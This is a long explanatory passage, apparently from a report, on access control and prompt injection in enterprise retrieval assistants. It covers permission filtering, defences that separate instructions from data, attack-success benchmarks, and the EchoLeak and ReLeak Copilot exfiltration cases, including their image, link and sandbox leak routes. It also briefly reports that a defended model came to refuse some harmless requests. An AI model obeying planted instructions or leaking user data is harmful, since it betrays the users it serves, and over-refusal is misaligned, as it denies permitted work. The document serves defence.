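The experiment tested whether retrieval came with any loss of quality. It used GPT-3, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Each user was a scientific author with access to the articles they had written or co-written, and the model had to continue an abstract after seeing its first 10%, 25% or 50%. The test sets held about 1,926 articles from the publisher Elsevier and 50,019 from arXiv. The experiment scored the model by perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts the real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain of each next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

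| Perplexity after 25% of the abstract | Elsevier | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no private text | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on all articles | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.50 | 10.4 |
| Retrieval from a random author's articles | 10.7 | 12.6 |

When the system could also retrieve from the body of the article whose abstract it was predicting, perplexity fell to between 7.4 and 8.6 across all settings. This test is generous because an article's body contains most of what its abstract reports. Retrieving from the authors' other articles is closer to writing about a new project, and the gain there was smaller but clear. Irrelevant text made the predictions slightly worse.

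The comparison with full fine-tuning is less convincing. The fine-tuned model did worse on arXiv than the original model, which suggests that this fine-tuning went badly more than it suggests that fine-tuning cannot help. Limited resources restricted the test of personal models to 50 abstracts per collection. After 25% of the abstract, retrieval scored 7.77 on Elsevier and 8.00 on arXiv, compared with 8.39 and 10.3 for the personal models, with access to the same documents. Even on a small sample, this is decent evidence that following permissions did not reduce quality compared with training on the same pages.

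### Filtering before or after the search

A system can apply the permission filter before it ranks the chunks or after. The order matters more than one might expect.

Suppose that for Ben's question about what a senior engineer earns, the pay bands, which he may not read, score 0.88, the guide 0.41 and the supplier page 0.36, and the system keeps the best two. If it filters first, Ben's context contains the guide and the supplier page. If it ranks first, it picks the pay bands and the guide, then removes the pay bands, leaving only the guide. If the pay bands were deleted from the wiki, the second method would add the supplier page to his context, even though the pages he may read had not changed. His answer can therefore depend on a page he may not read, so the second method fails the test even though no salary reaches the model.

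The first problem users notice with filtering after the search is bad answers. If eight of the ten best chunks are off limits, the model has only two to work with. The system can fix this by going further down the ranking until it has enough permitted chunks. With an exact search, where each score depends only on the question and the chunk, this gives the same result as filtering first. But large stores often use approximate search, where forbidden chunks can affect which permitted ones the search finds. Keyword search has a similar weakness if it weights words by how rare they are across the whole wiki. These effects leak little information, and for an ordinary company they probably matter much less than forgetting to switch the filter on.

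Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Privacy Conductor* that the order of the results can itself reveal information the requester should not have. In their design, the policy decision uses document identifiers, and the system fetches the text only afterward. They did not measure how much the ordering reveals.

Wherever the filter sits, it has to run before the model reads anything, because a check on the answer would have to recognise a salary even after the model had rounded it, translated it or turned it into a comparison.

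### Putting the filter in the database

A filter also needs the user's identity. *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, a September 2026 article by Carlay based on security reviews for public agencies, describes a common flaw he calls collapsed identity. The user logs in to the assistant, but the assistant queries the database through one service account with broad access. With one agency's team, Carlay ran two queries from the application side by side. Both succeeded, and neither showed which employee had asked. Ben got the pay bands through this same flaw.

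Carlay wants the application to pass proof of the user's identity to the database, which then applies the permissions. With row-level security, the database checks each row against the person asking, so a forbidden chunk never enters the search results, however well it matches. For regulated records, he has also had every chunk inherit its source's classification. He prefers enforcement in the database because it covers every route to the data, including queries that an agent writes for itself. He cites his own experience and gives no measurements, but his reasoning is sound, because a filter in the application protects only the queries that pass through that code.

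He also warns that the search index holds a copy of the company's most sensitive pages, as chunks and embeddings. If the wiki has careful permissions and the index does not, that copy is poorly protected. Permission to write to the index needs as much care as permission to search it, since anyone who can relabel a chunk can choose who reads it.

Row-level security is still access control, because it decides access row by row. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose that databases also enforce flow policies. These policies depend on which input rows contribute to which output rows. In one of their examples, the database drops any line of a public report that draws on fewer than three people. For Ana's company, such a rule could release average pay per team while withholding the average for a team of two. The rule amounts to a declassification that a person wrote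 in advance and a program applies. Their prototype, FlowGuard, rewrites each query so that the database checks the policy while calculating the result. In early tests on a standard database benchmark, it added almost no time to most queries. This works because a database can trace exactly which rows went into a sum. Nobody can trace exactly which of twelve chunks went into a paragraph that a language model wrote after reading them, and the paper leaves agents and their tools as a research problem.

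### Out-of-date permissions and over-shared pages

Wutschitz and colleagues assume that a change of label takes effect everywhere at once. A connector that copies permissions along with the text breaks this assumption. If Chloe leaves the pay team at nine in the morning and the connector next runs at midnight, the assistant will keep showing her the pay bands for 15 hours. The assistant is still non-interfering with respect to the labels in the index, but those labels are out of date.

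Checking every chunk against the wiki whenever a user asks a question would be accurate but slow. A reasonable compromise is to filter the search with the stored permissions, then check the remaining few chunks against the wiki. This catches withdrawn access but misses newly granted access, because the first filter has already removed those chunks. Making a colleague wait a day for a page is less harmful than letting them read it for a day too long. Neither check covers answers that users have already received, so saved chats and cached answers need their own labels and checks.

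An over-shared page is harder to catch because its label is current. If Chloe once copied the pay bands into a planning page that the whole company can open, then ℓ(planning page) includes Ben, D_{Ben} includes the page, and the assistant will quote it to him without breaking any rule. Before the company had an assistant, he would have had to stumble on the page or guess that it existed, but now he only has to ask about pay. Microsoft acknowledges that generative AI "amplifies the problem and risk of oversharing" because it brings up content so quickly. The remedy is the tedious work of correcting permissions, preferably before the assistant goes live.

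### How labels travel in Microsoft's products

Microsoft offers something close to Denning's join in a product many companies already have. An organisation defines sensitivity labels, such as General or Highly Confidential, and ranks them by priority. Microsoft says that when Copilot answers from several labelled items, the response shows the highest-priority label. New content that Copilot creates from those items also inherits a label.

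Under Microsoft's rules, an inherited label replaces a lower-priority label, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher-priority one. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for example because the destination is read-only, it does not add the text. Encrypted files can carry separate rights to view and to extract. If a user may view a file but not extract from it, Copilot normally offers a link instead of a summary.

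When labels can all be ranked from least to most restrictive, taking the highest is exactly Denning's join. Company labels often can't be ranked this way. Suppose that only the pay team can open files labelled Pay, only the lawyers can open files labelled Legal, and Legal has the higher priority. A document drawn from both would get the Legal label, and lawyers with no access to pay data could read the salaries in it. The correct label would admit only people who belong to both groups, and a ranking can't express that unless somebody creates a third label for it.

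Some of the gaps listed in the documentation affect wikis. A label on a SharePoint site does not pass to the pages on that site, so an answer drawn from a "Confidential" site can appear with no label. Copilot Chat also does not recognise labels on data brought in from outside through Microsoft's connectors. Microsoft says this second gap will seldom matter because such data rarely has labels, but that still leaves a wiki kept elsewhere without the protection of labels. Users' ordinary access permissions apply separately.

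Group chats depart more clearly from the theory. In Teams, Microsoft's Channel Agent checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone in the channel. If Chloe asks it a question in a channel she shares with Ana, it answers from D_{Chloe} and shows the answer to both of them. Microsoft warns the person asking, and administrators can switch the agent off. Chloe's decision to go ahead is arguably a declassification, though a poor one, because she makes it before she knows what the answer will contain.

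Software can fail to enforce a correct rule. A bug that Microsoft first identified on 21 January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to prevent this (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). It affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft issued a fix and said that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see" (quoted in TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*). That is a fair defence under AC-3, since users were reading summaries of messages in their own mailboxes. But the organisations had set a flow rule that labelled mail should not go into the assistant, and for some weeks Copilot did not follow it.

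### Guessing permissions from the question or the page

All these methods need somebody to maintain the permissions. It is tempting to let a model infer them instead.

*ControlNet* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer from a user's question whether they are acting outside their role. A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, differ between topics. ControlNet records the activations for a sample of each user's legitimate questions and flags new questions whose activations are too far from those. Yao and colleagues tested this on three small open models with a hospital dataset of more than 20,000 samples, divided among medical, finance, logistics and personnel staff.

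ControlNet's area under the ROC curve was about 0.91, which means that it rated a randomly chosen out-of-role question as more suspicious than a legitimate one about 91% of the time. Its accuracy, the share of questions it classified correctly, was only 67% to 72%. Such a gap often means that the scores are informative but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Yao and colleagues blame the similarity of the roles' subject matter, and the same difficulty would arise in Ana's company. A question about the payment for night duty is close in meaning to one about a senior engineer's salary, but Ben is entitled to ask only the first.

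ControlNet also controls topics rather than individual facts, and it offers no guarantee. If the search covers only D_{Ben}, nobody needs to judge whether Ben's question is suspicious. A detector might still be useful as an alarm, for example when somebody keeps trying to get at pages they may not read.

Thornton and colleagues looked at the other shortcut, in which a model reads each document once and writes its access list. Their system, Privacy Conductor, builds on contextual integrity, the view that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting, which cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A set of readers leaves most of this out, so Chloe can see the pay bands whether she is setting salaries or negotiating with a supplier. In Privacy Conductor, a fixed program called the gate checks a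 requester's role, the setting in which they hold it and their relationship to the person a document concerns. It refuses a doctor acting in an administrative setting, or one with no connection to the patient. The gate never reads the request, so the request's wording cannot change the decision.

With human-written labels, the gate made the right decision on all 2,520 combinations of 24 requesters and 105 synthetic, mostly clinical documents. This shows only that the program followed its policy. In a more informative test, seven configurations of six language models wrote the labels instead. They matched the human choice of sensitivity level on 78% to 86% of the documents, but the human access list on only 23% to 80%. As a result, the gate released between 9 and 64 documents to people not entitled to them, and refused between 26 and 100 legitimate requests.

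The models' labels also varied from run to run. When Thornton and colleagues had each configuration label the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. A majority vote over the five runs barely helped one model and made another worse than any of its single runs.

Thornton and colleagues argue that better models won't fix this, because the information about who may read a document isn't in the document. A model can tell from the text of the pay bands that it concerns salaries, but not that this company lets Chloe read it and not Ben, because somebody decided that elsewhere. The argument seems right, though the clinical data is a limited test of it. With so few human annotators, one can't tell how much of the mismatch is model error and how much is a matter on which two people would also have differed. The disagreement between runs doesn't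 have this problem. It would be sensible to let a model suggest how sensitive a page is and leave the list of readers to someone who answers for it.

Privacy Conductor assumes that everyone acts in good faith, and it controls only what reaches the model. When Chloe compares supplier and hiring costs, the gate rightly delivers the pay bands to her assistant, but it doesn't control what the assistant then writes on the supplier page.

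### The supplier page passes

All of these controls let the contractor's sentence through. The supplier page is in D_{Ana}, D_{Ben} and D_{Chloe}, so it is in the usable store for any audience the three of them can form. Row-level security returns it, sensitivity labels would not block it, and a gate like Privacy Conductor's would treat it as an internal document that any employee may read. ControlNet's role check would not flag Ana's question about a payment gateway, though ControlNet also has a separate detector for planted text.

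None of these checks has failed, because a set of readers records who may learn what a page contains, and everyone at the company may learn what is on the supplier page. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that the same mathematics would also work for integrity labels, which record how far a page may be trusted to influence actions. The assistant would then need a second label on each chunk, and somebody would have to decide which label to give a page that Ana's colleagues and an outsider wrote together.

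## Why a model does not reliably separate instructions from the text it reads

Ana's company could label the contractor's text as untrusted, show the label to the model, and tell the model to take facts from untrusted text but never orders. Models follow such a rule much more often in 2026 than they did in 2023, but not every time. A common argument for why they fail runs as follows:

1. The system message, the question and the retrieved chunks reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
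2. The model has learned to follow instructions wherever in that sequence they appear.
3. Whether a sentence is an instruction depends on how somebody is using it, not only on its wording.
4. So no filter and no training can guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction in a retrieved page.

If the conclusion holds, the company needs some protection that still works when the model gets it wrong.

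### One sequence of tokens

A chat window keeps the question apart from everything else, but the model never receives the window. It reads the assembled context as one long sequence, with marker tokens to show where each part begins. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates every token by mixing in information from the tokens before it:

out_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij v_j

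Here v_j is a vector that the layer computes from token j, and the weight a_ij sets how much of v_j goes into token i. The weights come from a softmax, which makes them all positive. In a model that applies this to the whole context, every word of the contractor's sentence has some influence, however tiny, on every word of the answer.

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for a value, such as a customer's name, and the database parses the command before filling in the value. The database can then store the name or compare it with other names, but it can't run it as a command, whatever characters the name contains.

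In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect the cure for SQL injection to work for language models. A database separates instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. According to David C, a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

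Putting instructions and data in one sequence doesn't rule out separating them. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, but their processors mark regions of it as data and don't execute anything stored there. This works because a processor executes an instruction in a distinct step, which the hardware can block. A transformer has no such step. It picks up the supplier's phone number and the contractor's sentence through the same weighted sums. A developer could block the sentence completely by setting the weights for the whole supplier chunk to zero, but then the model couldn't give Ana the number either.

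### Marking the retrieved text

Retrieved text can also carry a softer kind of tag, which the model can take into account but which doesn't bind it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed several in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The simplest puts a delimiter before and after the retrieved text. Datamarking inserts a special character between the words, so that even a fragment from the middle of a chunk carries the mark. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a simple code that a capable model can still read. In each case, the system message contains an explanation of the mark and an instruction not to obey anything that carries it.

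Spotlighting cut the share of successful attacks on the GPT models of the time from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on the models' ordinary work. Delimiters helped least, and encoding suited only the strongest models because weaker ones made mistakes decoding the text. These figures are historical and come from a fixed collection of attacks. Marking is still attractive for a wiki because it requires no retraining, and the retrieval program can mark each chunk as it builds the context. David C agrees that marking makes injection harder, but regards it as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

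### What the model has learned to obey

Marking text as instructions or data helps only if the model has learned to treat the two differently. Developers first train a model to predict all kinds of text, then fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers. In many of these examples, the request and the material it refers to are in the same message, so a model can do well in training by acting on anything that reads like a request.

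Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the result directly in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They took an instruction s, some data d and a short unrelated task x, which they called a probe. They ran the model g once with the probe in the instruction and once with the probe in the data. The separation score is the average difference between the two outputs:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s + x, d), g(s, d + x) ) ]

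D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E is the average over many examples. A model whose output is the same wherever the probe is placed scores 0.

D is hard to calculate for a commercial model, so the practical score uses probes whose answers contain a predictable word and is calculated by checking the model's output for that word. The score is the percentage of probes that the model ignores when they are in the data, counting only probes that it carries out when they are in the instruction. Suppose a model carries out 80 of 100 probes in the instruction, and 60 of those 80 in the data as well. It ignores the other 20 in the data, so its score is 20/80, or 25%.

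None of the models scored high. Better prompts and fine-tuning either made little difference or made the models less useful. The probes were harmless, so a low score shows that a model confuses instructions with the text it reads, not that an attacker could do damage. The low scores do support the claim that models of that period followed instructions more or less wherever they found them.

But training produced this habit, and more training might remove it. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried this in *StruQ*, which gives instructions and data separate channels. A front end puts reserved marker tokens around each part and deletes anything resembling them from the data, so that text in a page can't be mistaken for the boundary. They then fine-tuned small open models on examples in which the data sometimes contained a stray instruction and the correct answer ignored it. Afterwards, simple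 attacks worked less than 2% of the time, but attacks that a program had optimised against the model still worked often.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also shows the model what it should have avoided. Each training input x contains a planted instruction and comes with two answers: y₊, which answers the user's request, and y₋, which obeys the planted text. Training minimises a standard loss for learning from preferences:

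loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favors the good answer over the bad one more strongly than the frozen copy does. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the most successful attack in the comparison worked 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign.

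Most products need more than two channels because the model reads developer instructions, user messages and retrieved text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI taught GPT-3.5 to rank these in that order and to follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. They generated training examples where the model should comply and others where it should act as if it had never read the lower-ranked text. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their tests, and also improved against kinds of attack they had left out of the training. However, the model started refusing some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

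All three methods leave the words themselves unchanged. The word "call" in a chunk starts out with the same embedding as "call" in the system message, and the model has to work out from the surroundings which one it is dealing with. *ASIDE* (2025) changes this by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. One way to do this is to take the coordinates in pairs:

(e₁, e₂) → (−e₂, e₁)

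The dot product of the old pair and the new one is −e₁e₂ + e₂e₁ = 0, so the two versions of "call" are at right angles. The angles among the data words don't change. The change adds no parameters. In tests on several versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, models with this change separated instructions from data much better than the ordinary design at the same level of usefulness. Attacks also succeeded less often, even though the training had included no safety examples.

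A rotation is more like the processor's memory tag than a delimiter is, because it marks every token from the first layer on and a page's author can't remove it. It gives the model clear information about which tokens are data, but it doesn't block anything, and training determines what the model does with that information. The *ASIDE* tests also covered only single exchanges, where it is obvious which part is the instruction and which is the data.

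"Wherever they appear" therefore overstates how a current model behaves. Training has considerably weakened the habit of following instructions found in the text a model reads, but a weaker form of the premise still holds. The model's separation of instructions from other text is a learned tendency, which testers can sample but nobody can infer from the design.

### When a page is supposed to give instructions

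The on-call guide consists almost entirely of commands, such as "restart this service", "wait five minutes" and "ring the supplier". If Ana asks what to do, the assistant should report the commands to her. If she asks it to work through the guide and open a ticket, it should carry some of them out. The page is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the page alone which response is right.

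A company can avoid this difficulty with a rule that nothing in retrieved text is an instruction to the model. Wallace and colleagues did roughly this when they trained a model to ignore every instruction in text from web browsing and other tools. The rule is a good one for an assistant that only answers questions. The assistant can treat the guide's commands as facts about what the guide recommends, and the model does not have to identify who has authority over it.

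The rule is harder to apply once the assistant can act. If Ana tells it to follow the guide, she gives the guide some of her authority, and the model has to work out how much. One step might be to do whatever the supplier page recommends for the gateway. At three in the morning, Ana probably hadn't thought about whether she was authorising that too. A developer could make the assistant ask her at each such step, which is safe but removes much of the reason for having an assistant that acts.

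Even in plain question answering, the line between a fact and an instruction is less sharp than the rule suggests. If the supplier page says that callers should use the second number at weekends, that is an instruction, and it should change the answer Ana gets on a Sunday. A false phone number contains no instruction, so a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still pass it on, and it could do more harm. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists such "malicious data injection" separately from indirect prompt injection.

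### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that looks for planted instructions. It can check retrieved text before the main model acts on it, or check the action the main model proposes. Detectors are easy to add and update because they don't require changes to the main model.

The crudest kind of detector searches for known phrases. David C advises against relying on it, because people can rephrase an attack in endless ways. A trained classifier handles rephrasing better, but it has to distinguish attacks from all the harmless commands in a wiki. If each of the roughly 4,000 queries in the *EvidenT* pilot had brought five chunks into the context, or about 20,000 in a month, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks would have raised about 200 false alarms. If it removed those chunks without notifying anyone, some on-call guides would lose steps.

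Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses detectors at both points in some of its products. Detectors it calls probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently. If the chances of getting past each layer were independent, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But they may not be independent, because the same planted text has to get past both layers, and text that looks harmless to one model may also look harmless to another.

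### How often attacks succeed in 2026

The success rate of an attack means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts were not independent. The model failed quickly in some situations and resisted many attempts in others, and it is hard for a defender to know in advance which kind they face.

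Gray Swan has since built a larger benchmark from public competitions in which people tried to plant instructions that agents would follow. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers took part. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they tended to work on more than one model. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money.

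Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports its pre-release tests, includes results on the benchmark. An attacker succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-performing model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came in scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen. No attack worked within fifteen attempts in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to a wiki assistant.

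These results are excellent, but they depend on the version of the test. The Decoder earlier reported a rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. In the Fable 5.1 card, the same model's rate is 4.8%. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers began running the models with some additional classifiers switched on. The new attacks are the likelier reason for the rise. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

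Adaptive tests are harder to pass because the attacker adjusts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it tested. Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, Shade, trains on earlier Claude models and then gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without the probes and 2.05% with them. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. All the results below are for models that reason before they answer.

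| Stronger Shade attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, which seems fair because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it was attacking, and a real attacker who failed a hundred times would risk discovery. The contractor at Ana's company can edit the supplier page as often as the contract allows, but sees little of what the assistant does with it. Even so, the last column shows that a patient attacker got through in almost every scenario with probes switched on.

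The table also gives weak evidence that the layers are not independent. The probes prevented about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5, the model that was hardest to fool without them. Attacks good enough to get past Sonnet 5 may have tended to get past the probes as well, or the probes may work better with some models than others.

Fable 5.1's row also includes requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The product passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier suspects that it concerns hacking, which happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8 rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may mean that Fable 5.1 is very robust, or that the classifier diverted the most aggressive attacks and left the easy ones. The weaker model still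 matters to a company buying the product, because attackers can reach it.

A model's resistance to attack depends as much on where it works as on which model it is. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but on a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%. Against Fable 5.1, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 graphical tasks and succeeded twice in 2,800. Even allowing for differences between the tests, that is a large improvement in well under a year. Coding results over the same period appear worse. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in May, compared with none against Opus 4.6 in February, but this probably reflects differences in the attackers more than in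 the models.

None of these tests involves a wiki. They count an attack as successful when an agent takes an action it shouldn't, so a planted sentence that only made the assistant recommend one supplier over another would probably not count. A company concerned about that kind of influence will have to test for it separately.

### Can anybody solve it?

The premises explain why nobody has a guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but they don't prove that such a guarantee is impossible. The retrieval filter for confidential pages could be proved to work because it didn't depend on what the model did with its input. A guarantee about planted instructions would have to cover the model's own behavior on every text anyone might write, and no known method can prove that for a large trained network. Such a proof might become possible one day, or a new architecture might include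 the missing step where a check could go.

David C writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. For instance, the contractor, who can't open the pay bands, might trick Chloe's assistant into opening them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C recommends that they assume a language model will sometimes be confused and limit the consequences. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

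OpenAI reached a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks after the NCSC article. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees challenging. To lower the risk for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI trains a model to look for attacks and test them in simulation, then trains the agent to resist those that work. The attacking model found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. One planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

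The best reason not to demand a guarantee that a model will ignore strangers' instructions is that companies manage without one for their employees, who also read scam emails. But employees differ, so a trick that works on one may not work on another, whereas copies of a model are all alike. Anthropic says of its own products that one malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it.

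Developers can reasonably answer that attack success rates keep falling. In tests of Anthropic's browser extension in late 2025, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. The Decoder later reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios and suggested that the problem might be solved for browsers. The tests in the later card for Fable 5.1 used a different set of 110 environments, with ten attempts at each and attacks that testers had developed against an older model. Opus 5 failed in seven of these environments without safeguards, but neither it nor Fable 5.1 failed in any with Anthropic's strongest safeguards.

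The NCSC's position is compatible with the falling attack success rates. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is strong evidence that the defence stops those attacks, but weaker evidence that it will stop new ones, which somebody will write after studying it. How much this remaining risk matters depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only answer Ana's questions, a rare failure means a bad answer that she may not notice. If it can edit pages and send messages with Chloe's permissions, one failure can publish the pay bands. In that case, David C would put the main effort into safeguards outside the model that restrict its actions regardless of what it has read.

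## Reported leaks from enterprise assistants

The best-documented cases of an assistant sending private data to an outsider involve Microsoft's Copilot products. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published four sets of attacks, which they named EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. In each, text written by an attacker led Copilot to send a user's data to a server the attacker controlled. All four were demonstrations, which the researchers reported privately and Microsoft fixed. There is no public evidence that anyone used the attacks against a real victim.

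Three of the four reported leaks concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies buy, which searches an employee's mail, chats and files. The fourth, CoSnitch, concerns the consumer version, Copilot Personal, and is included because the two versions are similar enough in design. The CVE numbers below identify each flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Case | Where the untrusted text entered | What Copilot could reach | How data could leave | Fixed |
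|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Retrieved email | The user's connected Microsoft 365 services | Image that loads automatically | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Link the user clicked | Mailbox, calendar, SharePoint, OneDrive | Image fetched through Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Link the user clicked | Connected email, files and calendar | Request to an outside server | By 18 August 2026 |
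| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Retrieved email | Work emails, chats and files | Image fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents (CVE-2026-124132) | Retrieved email | Work emails, chats and files | Link in a file Copilot created | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Retrieved email | Work emails, chats and files | Program run by Copilot | 17 September 2026 |

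The second column matters most for a company wiki. Attacks in which Copilot retrieved the attacker's text could in principle also happen through a wiki page. When the text arrived in a link, it replaced the user's own question, so no change to retrieval would have kept it out.

### Emails that Copilot retrieved

EchoLeak was the first of these attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft about it in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. An outsider could carry out the attack with one email and no account at the victim's company. The email could stay in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email along with internal material.

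Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim still has to ask Copilot something, though, and as with Ben's question about holidays, the email has no effect if Copilot doesn't retrieve it.

*EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the attack, describes how the data left through an image. A browser displays a web image by sending a request to the server at the image's address. If the address contains private data, the owner of the server receives that data. Nobody has to press a send button, and the user may see only a missing picture.

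*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It came from the same team, which had become part of the network security company Cato Networks in September 2025. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three attacks began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

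One leak again used an image address, and Microsoft's own Bing service fetched the image. In another, Copilot saved an Office or PDF document with private data in a link, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link. The last used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in an isolated sandbox. The sandbox was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers still got data out of it.

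Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter first, within 50 days. The other two fixes took at least 83 days. Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Before the fixes, the only obvious way for customers to protect themselves was to limit what Copilot could read.

The separate dates suggest that Microsoft closed the three routes for leaking data one at a time. It could hardly stop Copilot from reading the user's email, since that is a large part of what people want it to do. An instruction in an email might therefore still influence an answer today, but an attacker would need another route to get the data out.

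Cato's researchers, quoted by Faisal, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have a point, because data left through an image in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether one weakness survived several fixes or researchers kept finding new ways to leak data through images. Faisal attributes ReLeak's other two exit routes to Copilot's growing abilities, since an assistant that can write files and run code has more ways to send data than one that can only answer questions.

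Such flaws are also getting easier to find. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), Cato used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine the attacks. Microsoft and criminals can both do the same.

### Links that carried a question

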